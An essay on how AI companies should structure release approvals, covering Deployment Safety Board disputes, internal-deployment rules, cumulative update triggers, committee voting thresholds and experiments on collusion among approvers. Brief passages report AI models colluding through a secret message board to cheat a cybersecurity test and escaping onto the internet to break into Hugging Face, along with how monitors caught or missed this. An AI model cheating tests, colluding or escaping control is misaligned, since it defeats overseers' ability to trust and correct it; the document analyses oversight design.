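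One way to fix this is to reverse the default, so that every change to a model or its permissions is logged and the approval rule applies to it unless a named person outside the product team signs an exemption. All the approvers can see the exemptions, and any one of them can call a case in for review. A single approver can do this, even if release itself takes only three votes out of five, because a needless review wastes some days of work, while a wrong exemption means that the approvers never look at the model.

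A company that changes its products every day would fill the log with trivial exemptions, and approvers who receive four hundred a month will stop reading them. Standing exemptions for narrow classes of change, such as a new button or a translated menu, would keep the log short enough for approvers to read.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review models before release. One well-known dispute over the board is about a test that went ahead without its approval, and another is about whether a model needed its approval at all.

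Microsoft apparently ran a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing in late 2022, before the model was public. The DSB hadn't yet evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, which reported the trial testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee. Campbell said the model was not a huge risk in itself, but that the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low. Courthouse News reported that the testimony was about "ChatGPT test versions", which is probably a mistake, since the other accounts refer to GPT-4.

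Microsoft at first denied this, with its spokesman Frank Shaw telling *The New York Times* that the Indian tests hadn't involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*. Madhyamam dates the confirmation to after that investigation, though it may have come earlier. thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, also treats the magazine's account as confirming the story. It now seems safe to say that the test took place without the board's approval.

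Who at OpenAI knew is much less clear. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that nobody told its leadership about the test at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from people lower down. But the article also says that the chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to mention the test at a board meeting, which is a fault only if he knew about it. The director Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after the meeting. Windows Central also reports that Altman was present and didn't mention the test, and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations", without making clear which ones. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

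The directors had a related complaint. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the joint body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this account is accurate, the directors wrongly believed that the control had worked for all three changes.

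The model in the other dispute appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing company, but according to Khaleej Times she also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes it less likely that she was acting on a grudge. Her testimony is still one side of a private conversation, and it doesn't establish whether the DSB's terms covered the model.

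I think the Turbo dispute is the more useful of the two for someone drafting a rule, because it could have happened with everyone acting in good faith. People will disagree about whether a new version of an approved model needs its own approval. Murati heard about the exemption by word of mouth from the executive with the most to gain from a quick launch, who cited somebody else's opinion. If the rule had required the lawyers to send any exemption to the DSB in writing, the DSB would have had a document, or the model would not have been exempt.

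The Indian test calls for two other provisions. The rule should count a test as a release once any member of the public is using the model, whatever the company calls the test. It must also bind partners who hold a copy of the model, since otherwise they can launch it without approval.

### Internal use

Critics of approval at public release say that by then the model may have been running inside the company for months. The events of 2026 gave them a good deal of support. OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks that models taking a cybersecurity test had begun to collude on how to cheat, using a secret message board, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. (These models were under test, so even an approval step at internal deployment would have come too late for them.)

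The written rules are also thinner for internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the risk that a model gets around oversight for externally deployed models, but for internal ones only "in some cases". OpenAI's older framework goes further for cybersecurity. It requires a model at the High level to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but doesn't define "large-scale". For a model that is High in AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls, which is odd because a model would speed up AI research mainly inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the internal safeguards for GPT-5.6, which the company was treating as High for cybersecurity.

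Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that its "frontier compliance framework", which supplements the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to thezvi's summary of their exchange, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

There is a case for flexibility, because employees at a large developer may start thousands of sessions with a model in a day, and no committee could approve each one. Early internal use also lets a company find faults while they affect only its own staff. Developers would rather monitor the model continuously and step in when something looks wrong. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the record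 of the Hugging Face attack through its new system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

A replay of a known incident is a fairly easy test, since the engineers knew what they were looking for. The September escape is better evidence, because the system caught it live. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the model was already on the internet by then. Monitoring also has a substantial overhead, which Constantin put at about 20% of compute.

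I suspect the two sides' rhetoric is further apart than it needs to be. Monitoring can limit the harm from a bad decision about access, but somebody still has to make that decision. A rule can require approval for the conditions that sessions run under, rather than for each session. The company would need one approval before staff outside the research team first use a model, and another before the model gets a new class of permission, such as access to the live internet or to the code that monitors it. Turning the monitoring off would also need approval. This would mean perhaps a handful of decisions per model, which a committee can manage.

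### Splitting a release into updates

Suppose a rule requires approval for any update that raises a model's score on a hacking test by 10 points or more. Over six months, a team ships six updates, each of which raises the score by 4 points. The model then scores 24 points higher than the version the approvers signed off on, but none of the updates needed approval. A company that ships small improvements every month will end up in this position without planning to.

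OpenAI's wording partly guards against this, because its main test compares a deployment with a fixed threshold, however small the latest step was. A model that approaches the High level in small steps should at some point have a plausible chance of reaching it. The gap is between High and Critical. Once a Safeguards Report for High exists, a model can improve a great deal before it has a plausible chance of being Critical. The only example on the list that clearly fits is the one about "unexpectedly significant" gains, so six gains of the expected size might never qualify.

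Permissions can add up in the same way. A model might be given access to the company's Slack messages on Monday, its code on Wednesday, and the internet on Friday so that it can look up documentation. Each change looks harmless, but together they let the model read the company's secrets and send them out.

The remedy is to measure from the last version that the approvers signed for, rather than from the last version released. If *C* is a model's score and *d* the permitted rise, the faulty rule compares each update with the one before it:

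*C*(new) − *C*(previous release) ≥ *d*

The cumulative rule changes only the baseline:

*C*(new) − *C*(last approved version) ≥ *d*

With 4-point updates and *d* = 10, the third update now needs approval because the count has reached 12 points. If the approvers sign, the count restarts, and the sixth update also needs approval. The team therefore has two reviews in six months, compared with none under the other rule.

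Points on a test stop working near the top of the scale. A model that goes from 90% to 98% has gained only 8 points, but its failure rate has fallen from 10% to 2%. So a usable clause needs more than one measure. It could require a new approval when the proposed version differs from the last approved one in any of these ways (the numbers are only illustrations):

- its score on an agreed capability test is at least 10 points higher, or its failure rate is half as high or less;
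- its training has used at least twice the effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw calculation;
- it has a tool, a permission or a group of users that the approvers didn't sign for, or it lacks a safeguard that they did;
- six months have passed.

OpenAI once used a version of the compute measure, pledging in December 2023 to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training, as ETV Bharat reported. If successive updates each added 20%, the fourth would trigger an evaluation, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. The pledge required only tests, not approval, and the 2025 list of covered deployments has no such interval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does use a cumulative baseline, since the company checks every six months whether a model's capabilities have materially changed since the last update to its report. But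 a material change leads only to a new report, which the company can skip if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

Insiders can still get around a cumulative trigger. If the product team picks the tests, it can pick ones on which the model's scores barely change, so the approvers should choose them. An executive could also submit a trivial update just to restart the count, and the approvers would sign off if they looked only at that update. The approval file therefore has to show how the new model differs from the last one they approved, including every small update shipped in between.

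## Deciding how many approvers must agree

Once a company knows which steps need approval, it has to choose how many approvers must say yes. Requiring more approvals stops more unsafe models but also delays more safe ones. How good this tradeoff is depends on how often each approver is wrong and whether they are all wrong about the same models.

### Two kinds of error

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone who checks it agrees, while in a polyarchy one person's agreement is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

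Suppose each approver passes an unsafe model with probability 0.2 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.1. These numbers and all the other inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has published error rates for release approvers. With two approvers, the choice between requiring both signatures and requiring only one matters only when they disagree, which happens with 32% of unsafe models and 18% of safe ones. Requiring both means refusing all of these models, which lowers wrong approvals from 36% to 4% of unsafe models and raises wrong refusals from 1% to 19% of safe ones.

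Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees with any threshold. If each of *n* approvers says yes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least *k* of them say yes is

*P*(*k*, *n*, *p*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* approvers out of *n*. Setting *p* = 0.2 gives the chance that the committee approves an unsafe model. Setting *p* = 0.9 gives the chance that it approves a safe one, and the remainder is the chance of a wrong refusal.

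If each approver independently has a 0.2 probability of passing an unsafe model, the probability that exactly two of three pass it is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096. The probability that all three pass it is 0.2³ = 0.008. A 2-of-3 rule therefore approves an unsafe model with probability 0.104, or 10.4%.

| Rule | Approves an unsafe model | Refuses a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20.0% | 10.0% |
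| 1 of 3 | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41.0% |

Adding approvers can reduce both the number of unsafe models released and the number of safe ones refused, while changing how many of a fixed group must agree reduces one error only by increasing the other. A 4-of-5 rule lets through slightly fewer unsafe models than a 3-of-3 rule and refuses less than a third as many safe ones, because one mistaken refusal no longer stops the release. It does take up the time of two more people. The note *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* also finds that requiring everyone's agreement, or only one person's, is usually not the best arrangement.

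The threshold can matter more than committee size. On a committee of seven, the minimum size for DeepSeek's committee, a simple majority of approvers like these would pass about 3% of unsafe models and refuse 0.3% of safe ones. Requiring unanimity would pass almost no unsafe models but refuse 52% of safe ones.

A company can also ask its approvers one after another and stop at the first refusal. This has the same error rates as unanimity but requires fewer reviews. Three approvers in sequence would carry out an average of 1.24 reviews for an unsafe model and 2.71 for a safe one, compared with three for either if they all work at once. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the sequence takes longer, which matters when competitors are racing for the same prize.

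The table also assumes that approvers are equally careful under every rule. In an earlier version of the 1986 paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let approvers choose how strict to be, and found that they are more lenient in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. The lower approver knows that the upper one will check the decision, and the upper one knows that the lower one has already looked. Their leniency is reasonable because it saves some good projects that a double check would otherwise reject, but it weakens the protection. If three approvers each pass 40% of unsafe models instead of 20%, unanimity lets through 6.4% of them rather than 0.8%. Each would have to pass 58% before the three together were no better than one approver who passes 20%.

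### Condorcet's theorem, and what independence means

The case for large committees goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each member has the same chance of being right, above one half. If their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

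The approvers in the table are right more often than not about both safe and unsafe models, so the theorem applies to them. Under majority rule, the share of unsafe models approved falls from 20% with one approver to 10.4% with three, 5.8% with five and 2.0% with nine. The theorem also implies that adding approvers increases errors when each approver is wrong more often than not. If each approver passed 60% of unsafe models, a majority of three would pass 65% and a majority of five 68%.

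Approvers are independent when their mistakes are unconnected. If a model is unsafe, learning that one approver missed the problem should not change your estimate of whether the next one did. Competent, independent approvers who look at the same model should still agree most of the time. Two approvers who never speak can fail to be independent if they both read the same faulty test report.

### When every approver makes the same mistake

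Now add a common cause to the example. Ten per cent of the time, something makes every approver say yes whatever the model is like: a doctored report, perhaps, or a chief executive who has let it be known that refusing would end a career. The rest of the time they judge independently, as before. If *c* is the probability of the common cause and *a* is each approver's chance of passing an unsafe model, the chance of a wrong approval under unanimity is

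*c* + (1 − *c*) *a*^*n*

With three approvers, the chance of a wrong approval is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 10.7%. With five, it is 10.0%. The two extra approvers reduce the risk by less than one percentage point, and adding more cannot bring it below 10% because they all share an influence. They also add delay and raise the rate of wrong refusals from about 24% to 37%.

The result holds even if each approver's error rate stays at 20%. This example adds a link between approvers but also makes each one worse, since one approver alone would now pass 28% of unsafe models. To keep the individual rate at 20%, the independent part of the error has to be about 11%, and three approvers under unanimity then still pass 10.1% of unsafe models.

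Halving the chance of a common-cause failure to 5% would reduce wrong approvals under a 3-of-3 rule to 5.8%, which adding approvers could never do. Two executives who control what all the approvers read can capture a committee of nine as easily as a committee of three. So a company with money for one improvement should usually spend it on a separate test report or on making an approver's appointment more secure, rather than on a sixth approver.

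### Signing because everyone else has signed

So far each approver has voted according to what she saw. She might instead think about when her vote makes a difference.

Criminal juries raise the same question, with convicting an innocent person corresponding to releasing an unsafe model. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) presents a model in which strategic voting undermines many lawyers' belief that unanimity protects the innocent. In this model, the risk of convicting an innocent defendant can grow with the size of the jury.

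Their argument applies to three approvers who must all agree. Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common, and releasing an unsafe model is as bad as blocking a safe one. One approver notices a warning sign that she would see in 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. On that evidence alone, the model is 89% likely to be unsafe. But her refusal changes the outcome only if both of the others approve, because otherwise the release stops anyway. So she asks what she would believe if both had approved based on their own evidence. In that case the chance that the model is unsafe drops to 28%, so she approves the release.

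If all three always reasoned this way, their signatures would carry no information and the reasoning would no longer hold. Instead, each ignores warnings only some of the time. With these inputs, three approvers each ignore 15% of warnings, and five each ignore 45%. Wrong approvals then rise from 3.4% with three approvers to 5.6% with five, while wrong refusals stay near a quarter. A simple majority of five, where nobody gains by ignoring a warning, approves 5.8% of unsafe models and refuses under 1% of safe ones, so requiring all five to agree prevents very few additional wrong approvals and still refuses far more safe models.

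*Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the name "Jury Paradox" for a related result, that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person does not approach zero as the jury grows. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that people in the laboratory sometimes vote as the theory predicts, but that the verdicts of whole groups fit it less well.

The paradox depends heavily on assuming that the two errors are equally bad. An approver who thinks an unsafe release is ten times as bad as a needless refusal won't sign at a 28% risk, whatever her colleagues do. In the three-person example, she votes honestly once she considers an unsafe release more than about 2.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. With five approvers, she must consider it more than about 51 times as bad. People have a reason to ignore their own warnings when the rule requires more agreement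 than the relative harm of the two errors justifies. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, three approvers under unanimity are probably safe from this problem.

### Committees that can talk

Feddersen and Pesendorfer also assume that jurors vote without discussing the case, whereas a release committee holds meetings. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (1997) added limited communication to this kind of model and found general conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer trial errors than any other rule.

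He reached a similar result when he added the possibility of a mistrial. *Nonunanimous Aquittals* (Povilonis, 2026) explains that in 49 states a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and otherwise it hangs. A sign-off rule is closer to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model in that respect, because a refusal doesn't need everyone's agreement. But a refused model can usually come back with a better filter, so a refusal has milder consequences than a final verdict would, and approvers have less reason to hold back from refusing.

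Discussion before a vote works well only among people who want the same thing. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) summarises a later version of Coughlan's model in which members take a non-binding straw poll before the real vote. Members report honestly under any voting rule if they would all agree after seeing all the evidence, but nobody can count on honest reports under any rule if members are known to differ in how much evidence they need.

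Austen-Smith and Feddersen give an example with three jurors that carries over easily to model releases. Suppose the heads of safety, security and research must all approve a release. The heads of safety and security would release a model only if all three approvers have favourable evidence, while the head of research would release it if even one of them does. The head of research has seen a warning sign. The other two will refuse unless their own evidence is favourable, so what he tells them matters only when both have favourable evidence. He wants the release in that case, so he keeps the warning to himself, and they approve a model they would have refused if he had told them.

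Under unanimity, an eager approver risks nothing by giving a false report, because he can still refuse if the discussion changes his mind. Under majority rule he can lose that protection. If he doesn't know how cautious the others are, his false report might persuade two equally eager colleagues to approve a model on which all the evidence was bad, and they could outvote him. With evidence that is right 80% of the time, this risk keeps him honest as long as each colleague has less than about a 64% chance of being the cautious type. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that this kind of uncertainty can support full information sharing under majority rule, but not under unanimity.

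The theory only partly fits a release committee. Everyone knows that the head of product wants to ship and the head of safety worries, so there is little of the uncertainty that gave the eager approver a reason to be honest. But much of the evidence in a release decision isn't private, and nobody can misreport a failed test that all the approvers can see. The theory applies best to information that doesn't reach the approval file, such as an engineer's remark in a corridor or an approver's own sense that the tests were too easy.

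Majority rules have their own weakness when approvers deliberate before voting. *Deliberative voting* reports that once jurors can deliberate, all rules short of unanimity allow the same set of outcomes. The proof, as *Deliberation and Voting Rules* explains, relies on everyone voting the same way after the discussion. If four of five approvers are going to sign and only three have to, the fifth can't change the outcome by refusing, so she may as well sign too. A real approver might refuse anyway, to protect her reputation or her conscience. If she signs, the record will show five approvals even though perhaps only three approvers supported the release.

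*Communication and Voting With Double-Sided Information* (2003) describes a two-voter setting in which a voter whose preference conflicts with her evidence follows the evidence only when the other voter's message confirms it. An approver who is eager to release a model might therefore fail to act on a warning that nobody else mentions. Asking approvers to write down their concerns before they meet would make it harder to ignore a warning that only one of them has noticed.

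### The price of capture

Approvers can also agree to ignore a problem because someone rewards them for it. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this in 1986 with a model of an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the worker that she can hide but can't forge, and the worker will pay her to hide it. The owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much to report the evidence as the worker could offer her to hide it.

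An executive trying to win over an approver would more likely offer a promotion or a larger team than cash. Suppose he would gain 10 from an unsafe release and would have to give up 3 in favours, measured in the same units, to get one approver to sign against her judgement. If he needs one signature, the deal is worth making. If he needs four and all the approvers are inclined to refuse, he would have to give up 12, so it isn't. If two of them already want the release, he needs to win over only two more, and the total falls to 6, so the deal is worth making again.

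Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, gave a subtler reason for splitting authority. In their model, regulators can be corrupt, and the government divides both the tasks and the means of monitoring among several of them. A regulator who has only part of the information about a firm doesn't know how much it would pay for his silence, so he has to ask for less if he wants to be sure it will accept. The government can outbid these smaller side deals more easily, so separation improves welfare.

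These regulators hold different information, which is the important detail for sign-off rules. Five approvers who read the same file aren't separated in this sense. A company could separate three approvers by giving one the results on biological weapons, another those on security and the third those on internal use. A 2-of-3 rule would then be a mistake, because the two who hadn't seen the security results could outvote the one who had. A *k*-of-*n* rule suits several people judging the same question, but all of them have to say yes if each is judging a different one.

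If the evidence is split so that only one approver sees the security results, an executive who wants to bury a failed security test has only one person to persuade. Having two approvers see each set of results would double that number but require more reading. Splitting the evidence can also make the ordinary work less efficient. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that dividing powers between two regulators reduced the regulated firm's excess profit but also reduced economic efficiency.

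Laffont and Martimort's result holds only for the cautious offers described above, which the firm would accept in any circumstances, and only if the regulators deal with the firm separately. Inside a company, an executive may be able to offer everyone the same thing at once, for instance by hinting that the whole safety division will keep its budget if the launch goes well. One favour then sways several approvers, so adding approvers no longer increases what the executive must offer.

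Approvers can trade favors without a contract. Chong and Huet (2016), who study collusion between regulated local monopolies, note that economists often model side payments as if an outside party enforced them, as a shortcut for collusion that lasts because the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. Colleagues also deal with each other repeatedly, so an approver who helps with one launch can expect help with her next hire without either side mentioning it. Chong and Huet also discuss how a regulator can exploit the fact that colluding parties may hide things from one another. People who share an office and a set of test results have less private information, so their deals are probably more stable than deals between strangers.

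An approver may favor the executives without any deal because she shares their hopes for a product, and requiring more approvers like her does not make sign-off harder to get. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) presents a model in which the regulator may identify with the industry, and a public hearing gives outside watchdogs a chance to change what he proposes.

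### Choosing the threshold

To choose *k*, a company needs rough estimates of how often its approvers make each kind of error, what share of the models they review are safe, and how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to refuse a safe one.

Raising the threshold from *k* − 1 to *k* changes the result only when exactly *k* − 1 approvers say yes. So the company has to decide whether it would want to release a model with that many approvals. Let *s* be the share of submitted models that are safe, *a* and *b* an approver's chances of a wrong approval and a wrong refusal, *L* the cost of releasing an unsafe model and *D* the cost of refusing a safe one. Rearranging Sah and Stiglitz's condition, the higher threshold is better when

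*L*/*D* > [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *b*)/*a*]^(*k* − 1) × [*b*/(1 − *a*)]^(*n* − *k* + 1)

The right-hand side is the odds that a model with exactly *k* − 1 approvals is safe. Suppose nine in ten submitted models are safe, and the approvers are those in the table. If four out of five approve a model, the odds that it is safe are about 461 to 1, so requiring a fifth approval makes sense only if an unsafe release is more than 461 times as bad as a needless refusal. If only three approve, the odds are about 13 to 1. A 4-of-5 rule is therefore best if an unsafe release is between 13 and 461 times as bad as a needless refusal. The wide range helps because nobody can estimate that ratio precisely.

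The ratio should differ from one decision to another, since some are much harder to reverse. With invented ratios for three kinds of release, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Decision | *L*/*D* | Best rule with three approvers | Best rule with five approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small preview that the company can shut down | 10 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| General release | 100 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
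| Publishing the weights | 1,000 | Never publish | 5 of 5 |

At a ratio of 1,000, the result is "Never publish" because three approvers of this quality make too many errors for any threshold to be worth using. The company would do better to refuse every request.

The common cause affects every threshold equally, so it doesn't change which one is best for a given number of approvers. But it can be large enough that even the best threshold isn't worth using. For a general release at a ratio of 100, a 10% common cause would make the 4-of-5 rule worse than releasing nothing. The rule would be worth having only if the common cause were below about 8%.

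Sah and Stiglitz also show that a company should require more approvals if a larger share of the models that reach the approvers are bad, and that it should raise the threshold when it adds approvers, but by less than the number it adds. They show that a higher threshold can also be best when approvers are weaker. If each approver passed 40% of unsafe models rather than 20%, the best rule for a general release would go from 4-of-5 to 5-of-5.

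The loss from a wrong refusal depends on what the team can do afterward. If it can fix the model and return in two weeks, *D* is the loss from a two-week delay, which makes a high threshold more attractive. But if the team can resubmit the same model unchanged, the rule starts to resemble a polyarchy, which gives rejected projects a second chance. Under a 2-of-3 rule, an unsafe model has a 10.4% chance of approval on its first attempt and a 28% chance over three attempts, if the approvers judge it afresh each time. The rule should therefore require a material change before a team can resubmit.

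Counting votes also treats every refusal alike, whether the approver has a vague unease or a test showing that the filter lets dangerous requests through. *Get rid of unanimity rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) proposes a majority rule with veto power, and shows that it leaves everyone at least as well off as the usual forms of unanimity do. Each voter can say yes, say no or veto, and the proposal passes if a majority says yes and nobody vetoes it. Voters can then express mild doubts without blocking the decision, so the group learns more about what its members think, and anyone with a serious objection can still stop it. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) reports that the paper's results point towards such a rule for bodies like NATO, which now decide by unanimity or consensus.

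A release committee could adopt a version of this rule that requires four of five approvers to say yes and lets any one of them veto the release by naming a specific safeguard that failed. The naming requirement matters because the theory behind the original rule doesn't cover an approver who vetoes a release to win a budget dispute.

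## What experiments and other industries show about adding approvers

In the formal models, extra approvers help most when each judges separately. Economists have tested whether people do this through laboratory experiments in which participants could take bribes. Hospitals and space agencies have long experience with the same problem, but none of the evidence comes from AI companies. In much of it, a second approver helps less than the models predict, often because someone who first said no later says yes.

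### One official or two

The four-eyes principle is familiar from banking and is also a standard recommendation against corruption. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in Munich.

In the basic game, a briber can send an official up to 12 units of play money, and the experimenter triples whatever he sends. The official can reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favour. The favour is worth 16 units to the briber, but it costs the official 4 and the public 24. The public's loss fell on either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could hope for more bribes.

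In other sessions, two officials had to agree. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and they voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they failed to agree even then, the honest option took effect, so either official could block any corrupt deal.

Officials deciding alone completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe and 42% of the time when they had to share it. If the two officials in a pair had decided independently, each at the 25% rate, both would have agreed about 6% of the time.

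The veto often failed after the first vote, when officials could still change their minds. When each official received the full bribe, the pairs disagreed in their first vote on 51 of 160 deals, and 37 of those 51 still went through. When they shared the bribe, they disagreed on 93 of 240 deals, and 49 of those 93 went through. If the first votes had been final, only 24% and 22% of deals would have succeeded, about the same as with one official. That comparison is rough, since people might vote differently if they knew they couldn't change their minds. But it suggests that a second official who votes separately made little difference in this game, and that nearly all the extra corruption came after the first vote.

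Schickora also read the messages. Only 12% of the 132 statements mentioned the harm to other people. In most of those conversations, somebody then argued for keeping the briber happy, and 82% of the conversations where this happened ended in a corrupt deal. Pairs also tended more than individuals to refuse small bribes and reward large ones, which encouraged the briber to pay more.

There are reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a release committee. The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials, participants earned about 14 euros each, and nobody could catch or punish them. Above all, both officials gained from every successful deal, whereas a head of safety may gain nothing from an unsafe release. The experiment is therefore a better model of five executives who all hold shares in the company than of a committee with one member who holds none.

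The result has also appeared outside Munich. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether paying or taking bribes. German women were the exception, and behaved more honestly in groups.

### Why other bribery games came out differently

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch added the second approver on the bribing side. In their experiment, two potential bribers who couldn't talk to each other both had to agree before a bribe was paid. The second briber made no difference when people played once, but there were fewer bribes when they played repeatedly.

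Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that participants could talk in the experiments where the principle failed, but not in this one. She tested whether communication explained the difference in an experiment with 177 participants at the University of Passau. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, which succeeded only if both accepted. Only some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

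Each official accepted 50% of bribes without the chat and 52% with it, but the share that both accepted rose from 25% to 41%. The 25% is what we would expect if the two officials decided independently. The chat made them agree more often, since the share of bribes that both rejected also rose, from 25% to 38%. More frequent agreement weakens the protection of a two-signature rule even if neither official becomes more willing to take bribes.

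Horten's study is a student seminar paper and weak evidence by itself. She rewarded participants with snacks and drinks, and the harm to society was tearing up a blank sheet of paper. She also appears to have treated every bribe as a separate observation in her significance test, although the same people made decisions in five rounds. Still, the pattern in her results fits Schickora's votes well.

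| Experiment | Who had to agree | Could they talk? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schickora | Two officials | Yes, after disagreeing | More corrupt deals than with one official |
| Bühren and colleagues | Groups of bribers and of officials | Yes | More corruption than with individuals |
| Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch | Two bribers | No | No change in a single round, fewer bribes over repeated rounds |
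| Horten | Two officials in both versions | In one version only | More bribes accepted by both officials when they could talk |

Talking can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments also differ in who is corrupting whom. Uncertainty also matters. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that the principle reduced corruption because it made the outcome of a bribe less certain. The benefit disappeared once the game included middlemen who knew the lowest bribe an official would take. A company's chief of staff collects the same information when he asks each approver before a meeting what it would take to get a signature, though he may see this as ordinary preparation.

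Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* uses the four-eyes principle as one of six examples of anti-corruption measures that critics call costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. That criticism seems too broad for AI releases. The bribery games are evidence against letting two people with the same interest settle a disagreement in private, and a company can avoid that while still requiring more than one approver.

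### Lying together

Two people can sign something false together without anyone offering a bribe. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) gave pairs of students in Germany a chance to lie for joint profit. The first player privately rolled a die and reported a number. The second player saw that number, then did the same. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros; otherwise, both earned nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds, knowing that one would be drawn at random for payment.

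Honest players would match about 3.3 times in 20. The 20 pairs reported an average of 16.3 matches, and half of the second players reported a match every time. People who rolled both dice alone also lied, but less, reporting an average of 11.0 matches.

The version most relevant to approvers paid the second player one euro per round whatever he reported. Matches fell to 8.3, still more than twice the number expected from honest reporting, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect, even though the second player decides whether there is a match. If this carries over to companies, it would help to take the launch bonus away from the approvers, or from whoever writes the report they read.

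Weisel and Shalvi repeated the two main versions in Britain and again found more matches when both players stood to gain. Doubling the payments made no difference. But the game leaves out a lot. The second player only reports a number of his own and doesn't check the first player's, and nobody could prove that either of them lied. The money also came from the experimenters, for whom people tend to feel little sympathy.

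*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 34 papers on groups that could lie for profit, with 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. Within groups, people lied more when their partners did, and lying increased as the game went on. Groups also lied more when more money was at stake and when no third party suffered. About 78% of the decisions came from versions of Weisel and Shalvi's dice game, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. None of the games had a penalty for lying, and people lied less in field studies than in laboratories.

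Two of these findings have opposite implications for AI releases. The very large financial stakes should make approvers more tempted, but the number of people an unsafe model could hurt should make them more honest. In *Scientific American*, Leib suggests making the harmful consequences more prominent. An approval file could, for example, describe what a failed filter would let a user do, next to the percentage of requests it missed.

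Checking people's work can also make them trust the checker less. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) let people report their own performance to a leader, who could choose whether to verify it. When leaders checked less often, people saw them as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and later trusted them with more money. A second study traced the effect to cheating that benefited both sides. A team may therefore come to like an approver more if she approves releases with little checking, even if nobody intends to corrupt her.

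### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals use a form of two-person approval in which both people usually have the same goal. Before a nurse gives certain medicines, a second nurse has to confirm the patient, drug and dose. If each nurse missed one error in ten and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred.

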